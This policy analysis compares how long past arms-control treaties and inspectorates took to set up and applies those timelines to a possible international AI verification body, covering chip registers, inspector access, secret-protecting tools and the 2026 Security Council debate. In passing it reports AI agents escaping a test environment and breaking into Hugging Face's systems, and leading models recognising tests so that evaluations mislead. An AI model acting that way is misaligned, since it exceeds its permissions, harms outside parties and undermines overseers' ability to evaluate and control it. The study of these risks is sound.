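Treaties take different lengths of time to enter into force mainly because their rules differ, since states have ratified the more recent ones at similar speeds. The Chemical Weapons Convention reached 65 ratifications in 1,387 days and the test-ban treaty in 1,457, a difference of ten weeks. The treaty banning nuclear weapons took about three years and one month to reach 50, and the test-ban treaty took about three years. A new treaty that required 50 to 65 ratifications would therefore probably take three or four years to reach that number.

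A treaty that required fewer ratifications would enter into force sooner. The test-ban treaty received its tenth ratification after 17 months. Individual governments can move much faster when they want to. Fiji ratified 16 days after the treaty opened for signature, and Cuba, Rwanda and Tonga each signed and ratified on a single day. Japan, which had more at stake than Fiji, took less than ten months.

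A treaty can name the states that must ratify it and still enter into force quickly. The partial test ban of 1963, which prohibited tests everywhere except underground, named only the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States. Those three had negotiated the text and wanted it, so it entered into force within three months of signature. China and France never joined, but the treaty did not need their ratification. If the United States and China had already agreed on AI inspections, a treaty could name both with little risk of a long delay. Naming them in the hope of winning them over would repeat the mistake negotiators made with India in the comprehensive test ban.

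A low threshold creates the opposite problem, because a treaty can take effect without the states that matter most. The nuclear weapons ban entered into force fairly quickly, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Its early pace did not last either. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026) compares it with four other treaties over their first ten years and finds that it fell behind all of them after about three and a half years, shortly after it took effect. An AI treaty that any 50 states could bring into force could likewise take effect within about three years without giving anyone the right to inspect American or Chinese data centres.

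## Fast agreements and what made them fast

States that already want an agreement can conclude one in months. A convention on reporting nuclear accidents entered into force 184 days after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. UNSCOM, the Security Council's weapons inspection body for Iraq, carried out its first inspection 101 days after the fighting in the Gulf War ended. The Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, took about 17 years.

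Each count in the table starts at a trigger, the event that seems to have made the indispensable governments willing to agree. Picking the trigger takes some judgement, especially for the missile treaty and the Iran deal.

| Agreement | Trigger | Trigger to agreed terms | Agreed terms to effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syria's chemical disarmament | Sarin attack near Damascus, 21 August 2013 | 24 days | 13 days | 37 days |
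| Nuclear accident notification | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 153 days | 31 days | 184 days |
| Partial test ban | End of the Cuban missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 270 days | 77 days | 347 days |
| US–Soviet missile treaty (INF) | Gorbachev drops a key Soviet condition, 28 February 1987 | 283 days | 176 days | 459 days |
| Iran nuclear deal | Election of President Hassan Rouhani, 14 June 2013 | 760 days | 186 days | 946 days |
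| IAEA statute | President Eisenhower's proposal, 8 December 1953 | 1,050 days | 279 days | 1,329 days |

### The partial test ban of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 to discuss a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They initialled a text on 25 July, and their foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it entered into force on 10 October, 87 days after the talks opened.

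Those ten days of negotiation followed eight years of talks. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the talks began in May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to testing in a general disarmament plan. In 1958 experts from eight countries designed a control system with 170 to 180 monitoring posts on land and ten on ships. The three governments then negotiated in Geneva, almost without a break, from October 1958 to January 1962. They disagreed about who would run the posts, whether a government could veto inspections and how many inspections there would be.

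By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could tolerate. Neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

The negotiators avoided this dispute by leaving underground tests, the hardest to tell apart from earthquakes, out of the ban. That removed the need for on-site inspections, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains, because each side could detect the other kinds of test with its own equipment. Britain and the United States had proposed a similar partial ban in 1962, but the Soviet Union had rejected it.

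The Cuban missile crisis came between that rejection and the Moscow talks. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, stress that the three governments negotiated the treaty only months after coming close to nuclear war. The crisis probably explains part of the Soviet change of mind, but not its timing, since Premier Nikita Khrushchev did not publicly call for the narrower ban until 2 July 1963, eight months after the crisis.

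The treaty is good evidence that three willing governments can negotiate and ratify an agreement within a summer. But it created no inspectorate or any other organisation, so it is a poor guide to how fast they could set up an oversight body.

### The accident convention after Chernobyl

The Soviet government did not publicly acknowledge the Chernobyl accident for two days, while radioactive material drifted over neighbouring countries. On 21 May 1986, 25 days after the explosion, the IAEA's governing board decided to convene experts to draft two conventions, one on notifying other countries of a nuclear accident and the other on helping countries affected by an accident. Experts from 62 states drafted them in Vienna between 21 July and 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). The agency's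 General Conference adopted both texts on 26 September and opened them for signature the same day.

The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) could enter into force 30 days after only three states had consented to be bound. A state could consent by signing, without a separate ratification, and three did so on the first day, so the convention entered into force on 27 October. Several other governments said they were willing to apply the conventions before being formally bound, according to the IAEA's *Arrangements for Provisional Implementation of the Conventions Adopted at the Special Session* (1986).

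The convention on assistance had the same threshold of three but entered into force four months later, on 26 February 1987, so a low threshold does not guarantee a quick start.

The drafters could work from guidelines on reportable accidents and emergency assistance that the IAEA had written in 1983 and 1984. The duties were also light. A state has to report an accident that could spread dangerous amounts of radioactive material across a border, but it does not have to admit inspectors. Some governments complained that the convention's obligation to report promptly was too weak.

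Three members are very few for a worldwide reporting system, but more joined later, and the NEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)* now lists 136 parties, including four international organisations. Starting with three did no harm, because the early members lost nothing by promising to share information before others did. In contrast, a government that accepted a limit on AI development before its rivals did could fall behind them.

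### The missile treaty and its inspectors

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is stronger evidence that inspections can start quickly, because it allowed very intrusive ones and they began soon. President Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it on 8 December 1987. It required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, about 2,700 in total.

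Reagan ordered the creation of a US inspection agency on 15 January 1988, according to *A New Treaty, A New Agency*, a history of that agency. The two leaders exchanged ratifications on 1 June, and the first inspections took place on 1 July, 206 days after signature and 168 days after Reagan's order. By 29 August the two countries had inspected every site on the treaty's lists, 130 Soviet and 31 American.

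The new agency could draw on military officers and aircraft, and it ran mock inspections while the Senate was still considering the treaty. The inspectors also knew where to look, because on 1 June each government handed over updated data on its missiles, with the coordinates of every site and diagrams of the areas open to inspection.

Each government used its own inspectors to check the other, so nobody had to recruit an international staff, agree on how to share a budget or elect a governing council. The OPCW's founders had to do all three. So 168 days is a reasonable estimate of how long two rich governments would need to build an inspection force to watch each other, but it is probably too short for a body with many members.

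The treaty itself had taken much longer. NATO decided to seek talks in December 1979, but the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan two weeks later, which halted negotiations until late 1981, according to *Nitze on INF Terminology*. The Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe (ADST, *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods*, 2016). Talks resumed on 12 March 1985, according to *Overview of the INF Negotiations* (1987), a paper by ACDA, the US arms control agency. Six years passed between the first session and the signing, and the two sides were not negotiating for about sixteen months of that time.

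Most of the six years did not go into designing the deal. In 1981 Reagan had already offered to give up the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped its own, and the final treaty went further but kept that basic exchange. According to *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), 1987*, by the State Department's historians, the main obstacle from early 1986 was a Soviet demand that the United States also give up its missile defence programme. Gorbachev wavered on the demand at the Reykjavik summit that autumn, then returned to it. He dropped it in February 1987, and the treaty was ready ten months later.

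By then the Soviet Union had already accepted foreign inspectors once. In September 1986 it joined the United States and 33 other countries in adopting the Stockholm Document, which let states inspect one another's large military exercises with no right of refusal. The document was a political commitment, not a treaty, so no parliament had to ratify it, and it took effect on 1 January 1987, about three months after it was agreed. States carried out five small inspections under it in the first year, with four officers to a team.

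### Terms the Security Council endorsed

Governments can also combine the two routes by agreeing on terms and then asking the Security Council to endorse them. The Council's vote replaces ratification and either makes the terms binding or removes a legal obstacle.

Syria is the fastest case. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed many people near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes in response. On 9 September Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons. The American and Russian foreign ministers agreed on a framework on 14 September, and Syria deposited its accession to the Chemical Weapons Convention the same day.

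The convention would normally have bound Syria only 30 days later, on 14 October. Syria promised to apply it provisionally until then, which let inspectors start sooner. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a destruction schedule, and a few hours later the Security Council unanimously made it binding through resolution 2118. The first OPCW and UN team reached Damascus on 1 October, 17 days after the framework, and the destruction of equipment began on 6 October. By the end of the month inspectors had visited 21 of the 23 sites Syria had declared.

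Resolution 2118 was quick because little remained to decide. The Chemical Weapons Convention already defined the banned weapons and the inspectors' methods, and the OPCW had spent sixteen years training people in those methods. The later mechanism for assigning blame for attacks in Syria took 98 days to set up, and its terms of reference had to be settled first. When Resolution 2118 was adopted, Syria's government was also under threat of attack, much as Iraq's had been in 1991.

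The Iran nuclear deal moved just as quickly through the Council but took longer to carry out. Iran, the five permanent members, Germany and the European Union agreed on it on 14 July 2015. Six days later the Council unanimously endorsed it in resolution 2231. Formal adoption came 90 days after that, which gave the US Congress time to review the deal. Iran needed another 90 days to dismantle centrifuges, ship out enriched uranium and disable a reactor core. The IAEA confirmed on 16 January 2016 that Iran had done so, and the main sanctions were lifted that day.

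The deal was not a treaty and needed no ratification. The IAEA also already had inspectors in Iran, so hardly any of the 186 days went into setting up an inspectorate. Agreeing on the terms had been slow. European governments had started talks with Iran in 2003, and the parties negotiated for another 20 months after an interim accord in November 2013.

In both cases permanent members had written the terms before the Council met, so a veto was unlikely. The same sequence could work for AI if the United States and China agreed on inspections and then took the agreement to the Council. Judging by these cases, the endorsement might take a week or two, but it would not shorten the negotiations between the two countries.

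### The IAEA's slower start

Each of these agreements avoided at least one of the slow steps, and none founded a new international inspectorate. The partial test ban had no inspections, the accident convention let states skip ratification, and the missile treaty relied on national inspectors. Existing agencies supplied the inspectors for Syria and Iran.

One of those agencies, the IAEA, had taken almost three years and eight months to establish. President Dwight Eisenhower proposed it in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. A conference of 81 states approved its statute on 23 October 1956, and the statute entered into force on 29 July 1957.

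Ratification took only nine months of that. The statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from among Britain, Canada, France, the Soviet Union and the United States. The agency therefore could not start without most of the leading nuclear countries, but no single one of them could block it. The negotiators of the comprehensive test ban could have used a similar rule in 1996, but they gave each of 44 states a veto.

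The IAEA's board approved its first general rules for safeguards, the checks that keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons, in January 1961. Inspectors did not begin regular work until the early 1960s, at least seven years after Eisenhower's speech. That figure somewhat overstates how long the set-up had to take, because few countries had yet placed reactors under the agency's supervision and the Soviet Union was hostile to safeguards at first. Still, even with American sponsorship and wide support, the IAEA took more than three and a half years to be legally established.

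### How long multilateral agreements usually take

Famous treaties are a biased sample, since people remember the very fast and the very slow ones. Several researchers have measured larger groups.

The most useful data on negotiation times come from *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements* (Simonelli, 2011), which covers 168 agreements. *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (Guest, 2023), a Rethink Priorities report, uses that dataset to calculate averages for the period since 1945. Multilateral agreements took a mean of 2.9 years from the first written proposal to signature, and security agreements proposed by a great power took 3.2 years. Guest also found a mean of 3.4 years for American agreements with the Soviet Union or Russia on strategic nuclear weapons, counted from the start of formal negotiations. These figures are much lower than the 12 years usually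 given for the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose negotiation was unusually slow.

Other studies cover the time between agreement and legal effect.

| Study | Sample | Typical time |
|---|---|---|
| Korula | 61 environmental treaties, 31 European parties | Mean 4.2 years |
| Earlier study cited by Korula | 33 international environmental agreements | Mean 5.8 years |
| KEI, intellectual property | 29 agreements | Median 3.6 years |
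| KEI, other subjects | 21 agreements | Median 1.9 years |

Korula (1992), in *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, measured how long each European party took to become bound after a treaty's adoption. The parties' averages ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 years. Treaties on air pollution and the ozone layer took 2.5 years on average, compared with 5.2 years for treaties on river and sea pollution, perhaps because atmospheric problems had received more press coverage and scientific attention.

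The type of government seems to have mattered less. The communist countries of Eastern Europe, whose parliaments approved whatever their leaders wanted, averaged 4.1 years, while members of the European Community averaged 4.3. Korula suggests that rivalries within the bureaucracy slowed the communist states about as much as debate slowed the democracies. If so, there is little reason to assume China would ratify an AI treaty quickly just because its legislature would not resist.

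KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force*, a table of 50 agreements, compares treaties with different thresholds. The intellectual property treaties required a median of only five states but took nearly twice as long to enter into force as the others, which required a median of 20. A low threshold evidently does not help much when few governments care about the subject. The 1992 climate convention, by contrast, needed 50 ratifications and entered into force in under two years. The nuclear weapons ban took more than three years to collect the same number. (The table misdates the landmine treaty by ten years, which distorts the mean but barely affects the median.)

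Adding Guest's 2.9 years of negotiation to KEI's 1.9 years gives just under five years from first proposal to entry into force. This sum is crude because it combines a mean and a median from different samples, and it leaves out set-up time.

All these averages probably underestimate how long a new treaty would take, because they mainly cover treaties that succeeded. Korula left out the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention because it was not yet in force ten years after adoption. KEI lists several agreements that had not taken effect, but they cannot be included in an average without a date of entry into force. Talks that collapsed without a text do not appear at all.

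Guest found that past agreements in five groups took a weighted average of 4.5 years, and then estimated that an American-Chinese agreement on AI training would take about four years, with a 90% range of two to eight. The estimate counts from when the public and elites in both countries have become seriously alarmed about AI, and it assumes that the two countries then negotiate. Guest expected fear of catastrophe to speed up an agreement.

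The 4.5-year average depends heavily on one group, the safeguards agreements that richer countries made with the IAEA after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. These took a mean of 9.4 years from joining the treaty to the agreement's entry into force, which includes periods when a government was in no hurry to negotiate. The weighted average of the other four groups is about 3.3 years.

### Which explanations hold up

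In all the fast cases, the governments whose agreement was essential wanted a deal by the time the final negotiations began. This is almost true by definition, since an unwilling government would have slowed the negotiations. It is harder to tell what else helped.

The most obvious explanation for a fast agreement is that it had few parties, and there is statistical support for this. Rose and Moser examined 88 regional trade agreements concluded between 1988 and 2009 and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when the countries came from different regions. Talks finished sooner among richer and more open economies.

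Negotiations between two parties can still be very slow. Outlook India's *Slow Vs Quick* lists three years for SALT I, the first American-Soviet agreements limiting strategic weapons, and ten for START, which cut them. The World Economic Forum (2016), reporting on a study of 20 American trade deals, says the negotiations with Jordan took four months. The deal with Panama took eight and a half years from launch to implementation, partly because of concerns about labour practices and tax transparency. Large groups are sometimes quick. The 62 countries that sent experts to Vienna after Chernobyl finished their drafts in under four weeks, and in the 1940s the 23 governments in the first round of global tariff talks took about six months to agree on 45,000 tariff cuts.

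Shocks have a mixed record too. Chernobyl, the Cuban missile crisis and the sarin attack in Syria all preceded quick agreements. But in March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded at Bikini atoll with almost twice the expected force, and the fallout sickened islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. This alarmed people around the world, but governments still took more than nine years to ban such tests. One difference is that nobody had worked out a test ban in 1954, while by 1963 the options were familiar. A shock may produce a fast agreement only if governments already have a proposal they could sign.

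However, earlier drafts are not enough by themselves. The Soviet Union took about a year to accept the idea of a partial test ban after it was offered, and six years to accept Reagan's missile proposal. Preparation seems to shorten the final negotiation but not to make it start much sooner.

Modest duties helped in 1963 and 1986, when states accepted no inspections, but they don't guarantee speed. A 1973 agreement on classifying the images used in trademarks imposed very light duties and needed only five states to join, yet it took twelve years to enter into force. The missile treaty was far more demanding and took six months. Disputes over how to check a duty may slow governments down more than the size of the duty does.

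Even an AI agreement with modest limits could run into that dispute. Daley considers an American-Chinese arrangement under which each country would declare large AI training runs in advance but could still proceed with them. This would be less restrictive than a cap on AI capabilities, but it would still need tamper-evident records from data centres, and inspectors could ask for access when the evidence looked suspicious. Each extra check would risk exposing secrets, the same problem that held up the chemical weapons talks.

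An existing agency saves the most time after governments have agreed, as it did in Syria and Iran, and helps less in getting them to agree. Richer countries took an average of 9.4 years to bring their safeguards agreements into force, even though the IAEA was already operating. Simonelli found that when an international organisation made the first proposal, security negotiations lasted longer and other negotiations were shorter. The security negotiations may have lasted longer because organisations tend to take up the harder security problems, or because governments are more wary of proposals they did not write. An existing agency is not always necessary. The United States was able to build its missile inspectorate in 168 days because the two sides had already settled what its inspectors would count and where they could go.

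## What an AI inspectorate needs before its first inspection

A Council resolution or a treaty could legally establish an AI inspectorate, but its inspectors would still need to know what to look for, where to look and what they are allowed to see. UNSCOM got through this stage in 67 days, partly because chemists already knew how to identify a nerve agent and governments lent it experts. An AI inspectorate could borrow some of what it needs, but some of the tools do not exist yet.

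| Requirement | Readiness in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Definition of what is regulated | Exists in some laws, but states would have to agree on a common one |
| Declarations of data centres and chips | Partly exist, and a full register would take under a year |
| Access to private companies | Rules can be borrowed from the chemical convention, but would need domestic laws |
| Tests of model capability | Exist, but are too unreliable to settle a dispute |
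| Protection of secrets | Borrowed rules would help, but the technical tools are at the pilot stage |
| Staff | Governments could lend some |
| Money | No source yet |

### Defining and declaring what is regulated

The easiest definition to borrow is a threshold of computing power. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. The United States also had a reporting threshold until it revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that such thresholds go out of date quickly, because the computing power used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in 20 months, and would grow about 360-fold in the time the chemical convention took to go from signature to entry into force. A treaty would therefore need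 to let the inspectorate change the threshold without a new round of ratification.

A threshold is also only a rough measure of danger. Inspectors could prove that a model stayed below a limit without anyone knowing whether the limit made it safe, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

Governments have been negotiating over autonomous weapons for more than ten years without agreeing on a definition, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*. In 2025 they were debating whether to keep the word "lethal", and whether a weapon must identify targets as well as select and attack them. These disputes are about which weapons the rules would leave out, and governments negotiating over AI would have the same reason to argue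 about wording.

Chips are easier to define. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), borrow the criteria from American export controls. They estimate that a register of who owns AI chips and where they are would take less than a year to set up. Inspectors could then visit the declared data centres and check a random sample of chips. The hard part would be registering existing chips, since there are millions of them and nobody has tracked them centrally. New ones would be easier to track, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips.

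The United States and China could declare most of the computing power that matters. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A register of every data centre that uses more than one megawatt, enough for about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, would be far longer and involve many more governments.

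The United States and China already collect some of this information. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that certain foreign data centres approved to receive American chips must keep inventory logs and report to the US export control agency twice a year. China requires models to be registered and tested, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But Ansari found that the EU, American and British approaches all relied on companies' own figures for computing power, with no independent technical check.

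### Getting into private companies

UNSCOM settled its access rules within weeks, but it was dealing with Iraq, which had just lost a war. Private companies own much of the world's AI equipment, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, which covers private industry, is a better model. Its rules on managed access and on how often inspectors may visit could be adapted for AI. The domestic laws needed to apply those rules could take years, as they did in the United States.

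AI companies have started to let outsiders in on their own terms. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that AI labs agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An inspectorate might reuse the auditors' procedures, but a company's contract with its auditor doesn't give foreign inspectors the right to enter.

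AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes much broader access. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies and could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. The article argues that this needs no new technology, because companies already record most of this information for their own use.

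That is probably right about the technology, but the proposal needs far more political consent than a count of chips would. Each government would have to let a rival's inspectors read the code of its most valuable companies. According to the article, these secrets already leak through espionage and staff who change jobs, so the companies would lose less than they fear. But a government that tolerates some leaks may still refuse to hand over everything, especially if the same companies do military work.

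### Testing what a model can do

Nuclear inspectors take physical measurements that other experts can check against objective standards. AI has no equivalent for spotting harmful behaviour in advance, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) similarly notes that chemical weapons inspectors check whether a substance is present, whereas experts can disagree about whether an AI capability is dangerous, which AI inspectors would have to judge.

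Companies and governments already test AI models for dangerous capabilities. But the UN's scientific panel calls evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and warns that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests, which can make the results misleading. Scher and Thiergart add that inspectors would have to confirm that the model they test is the one the company uses.

The tests would also need constant revision. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work. An inspectorate founded soon could more reliably count chips and check records of how companies used them than judge whether a model was safe.

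### Protecting secrets

Managed access protects secrets that an inspector might see in a building. It works less well for software, because an inspector who reads a model's code has learned the secret. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a way to check a company's computing without reading it.

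First, equipment in the company's data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters that fixes which data and code the chips used without revealing them. The company later loads the real data into a neutral data centre that both governments have inspected and neither can copy from. Computers there confirm that the data match the commitment, run the agreed tests, and release only the result.

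Some AI chips already have security features that could produce these commitments. Another option is to attach new equipment to the network. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a research method of this kind for recording traffic at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors would need further tools to tell from the record whether the computing behind it followed the rules.

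Engineers have begun testing such equipment on real chips. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's own pilot, which uses network monitors and repeated computation on one rack of Nvidia chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, runs a testbed in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including failures. These are useful steps, but one rack is a tiny part of a large data centre, and the account comes from the people building the tools.

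Daley argues in War on the Rocks that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. Better analysis of monitoring data, for example, would catch more violations but also let inspectors infer more about activities the agreement does not cover.

### How long the tools would take

| Tool | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection of declared data centres | Available now | Scher and Thiergart |
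| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Little preparation | Baker and colleagues |
| Register of chips and data centres | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on chip location by signal delay | About 1 year | Avellar and Grunewald |
| The same checks, secure against a hostile state | 2–4 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Narrow-purpose monitoring devices outside the chips | Perhaps several months | Harack and colleagues |
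| Tamper-proof, multi-purpose devices added to chips | 2–5 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 years | Scher and Thiergart |
| Meters built into new chips | 1.5–4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Ansari |

The estimates differ partly because they assume different opponents. Signal-delay checks time how long a chip takes to answer servers in known places. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald think such checks could be running in about a year, and they would be satisfied with a tool that makes smuggling more expensive. Scher and Thiergart assume that a government may spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. A tool could therefore be useful to the American export agency years before Washington or Beijing would trust it to monitor the other.

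For the MIRI estimates, Scher and Thiergart also assume great political will in every major country, similar to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and say they have low confidence in most of the numbers, which were quick, preliminary guesses. The same tools would presumably take longer with ordinary budgets and diplomacy.

In the Oxford report, Harack and colleagues think that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. They deliberately assume a hard case, in which developers can spread training across many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, and the rules cover even secret military uses. An agreement that exempted military computing might therefore be verifiable sooner. But the estimate also depends on governments paying for the work and installing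 the equipment. Without that, Harack and colleagues expect AI computing to remain largely unverifiable.

The five years have probably not started. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, August 2026) still described the people working on this technology as a small group of engineers. A few weeks earlier, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop such tools, a request that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, according to AI Frontiers.

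Meters built into chips would take the longest to put in place, because companies would have to replace much of their existing equipment. The two stages together would take five and a half to eight years. Ansari warns that this is about as long as chip manufacturing may stay concentrated enough for governments to insist on such meters.

The set-up time also depends on the rule being enforced. A rule that bans large training runs but lets companies keep serving customers is hard to check, because both activities use the same chips. But training requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than serving customers does. Governments could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, and inspectors could check those limits without seeing any code. An online forum post, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, estimates that some versions of this could be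 securely in place with a year's notice.

A complete halt would be the easiest rule to verify. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey whose author disclaims expertise, concludes that a pause in training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be switched back on. Inspections could therefore start quickly under a very strict agreement, but such an agreement would cost companies more, and governments would be harder to persuade to sign it.

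Another forum post, *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, describes a hypothetical crisis in which the United States and China reach a first deal in two to four weeks, then an interim one that gives them about three months. That is too short to build the technical tools in the table, except perhaps the simplest monitoring devices, so the interim deal would have to rely on human inspectors or another extension.

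### Staff, money and the national AI institutes

An inspectorate would not need a huge staff at first. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. They estimate that OPCW and IAEA inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, whereas senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 100 inspectors would cost $8–13 million a year at the agencies' rates and $50–300 million at the AI companies' rates. The top figure is more than twice the test-ban commission's annual budget.

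Few inspectors would need to be top AI engineers, since counting chips and checking inventories takes different skills. Inspectors who evaluate models or monitoring software would be the hardest to hire. The OPCW limits its inspectors to seven years in the job, so it already loses experienced people.

The obvious way to save time is to borrow staff, as UNSCOM did. National AI institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, are the most likely to lend them. The best-known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which has hired people from American AI developers to work temporarily in government, according to tomsmilton in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*. It was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, which suggests that at least one company trusted it with a sensitive system.

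The institutes could lend their tests, and people who know how to test models. They would be less help with data-centre security or chip inventories, for which an inspectorate might turn to export control agencies and nuclear inspectors. Britain's institute tests models by agreement with their developers, so its staff have little experience of entering a company that does not want them there.

Several AI safety institutes formed an international network in November 2024, but China was not among its founding members. An inspectorate staffed mainly from the network would look Western to Beijing, so China would have to lend staff too. It could draw on regulators who have experience with mandatory model tests.

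A deal between only the United States and China could avoid much of the recruitment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked at 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that two-country treaties used the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the INF treaty, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet, later Russian, missile factory for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Watching a data centre's gates for chips would be similar work, and Scher and Thiergart estimate it could be in place in under two years.

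Even existing national bodies can struggle for money. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the US export control agency for 2027, and Avellar and Grunewald think this would still leave it short of resources. They suggest using independent auditors accredited by the agency, but no accreditation system exists. UNSCOM began work before the Council had settled its funding, and an AI inspectorate might manage its first visits in the same way, but it would need more than loans and goodwill to equip thousands of racks of chips with monitoring devices.

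### The UN's scientific panel as a test of speed

The UN has already founded one AI body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly established it in August 2025 by resolution 79/325, which needed no ratification and no Security Council vote. Appointing the panel's 40 members and writing its preliminary report took about eleven months, and the report came out in July 2026.

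The members come from 37 countries and include two Americans, two Chinese and a Russian. They serve in a personal capacity. The United Nations report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse all of it. These arrangements made agreement easier than it would have been among government delegates with instructions from home.

The panel advises and does not inspect. Its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, so no government had to accept a limit on its own AI industry before the panel could start. It could also work from existing evidence, so it did not need a right to enter data centres, equipment that rival governments trust or a way to handle company secrets. Even so, it took almost a year to produce its first report, which it calls preliminary. An AI inspectorate would need the things that the panel could do without. UNSCOM started much faster than the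 panel, but it had most of those things.

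## What governments and legal scholars propose for AI

The United States told the other Security Council members in September 2026 that it opposes new global institutions for AI, and it can veto any resolution that would create one. Other countries could sign a treaty without the United States, but the treaty would then leave out the country with three quarters of the computing power in the world's largest AI supercomputers.

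### What the permanent members want

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). The meeting followed several incidents that summer. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days.

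France held the Council's presidency that month and called the meeting. According to NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), France argued that AI falls within the Council's responsibilities because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields. The argument matters legally because the Council can impose binding measures only after it finds a threat to the peace. But agreeing to discuss a risk is a much smaller step than voting for that finding.

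The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closest to asking for an oversight body. He urged states to write common rules within the UN, strengthen safeguards and set up a global mechanism for governing AI, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a report by the Chinese state news agency. He compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. That comparison may be less encouraging about speed than he intended, since the IAEA took more than three and a half years to establish, even with American sponsorship.

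The American speaker, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, said that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), he added that worries about losing control of AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving opinion piece, describes him giving the Council much the same message a year earlier. The incidents of summer 2026 had not changed the American position on global institutions.

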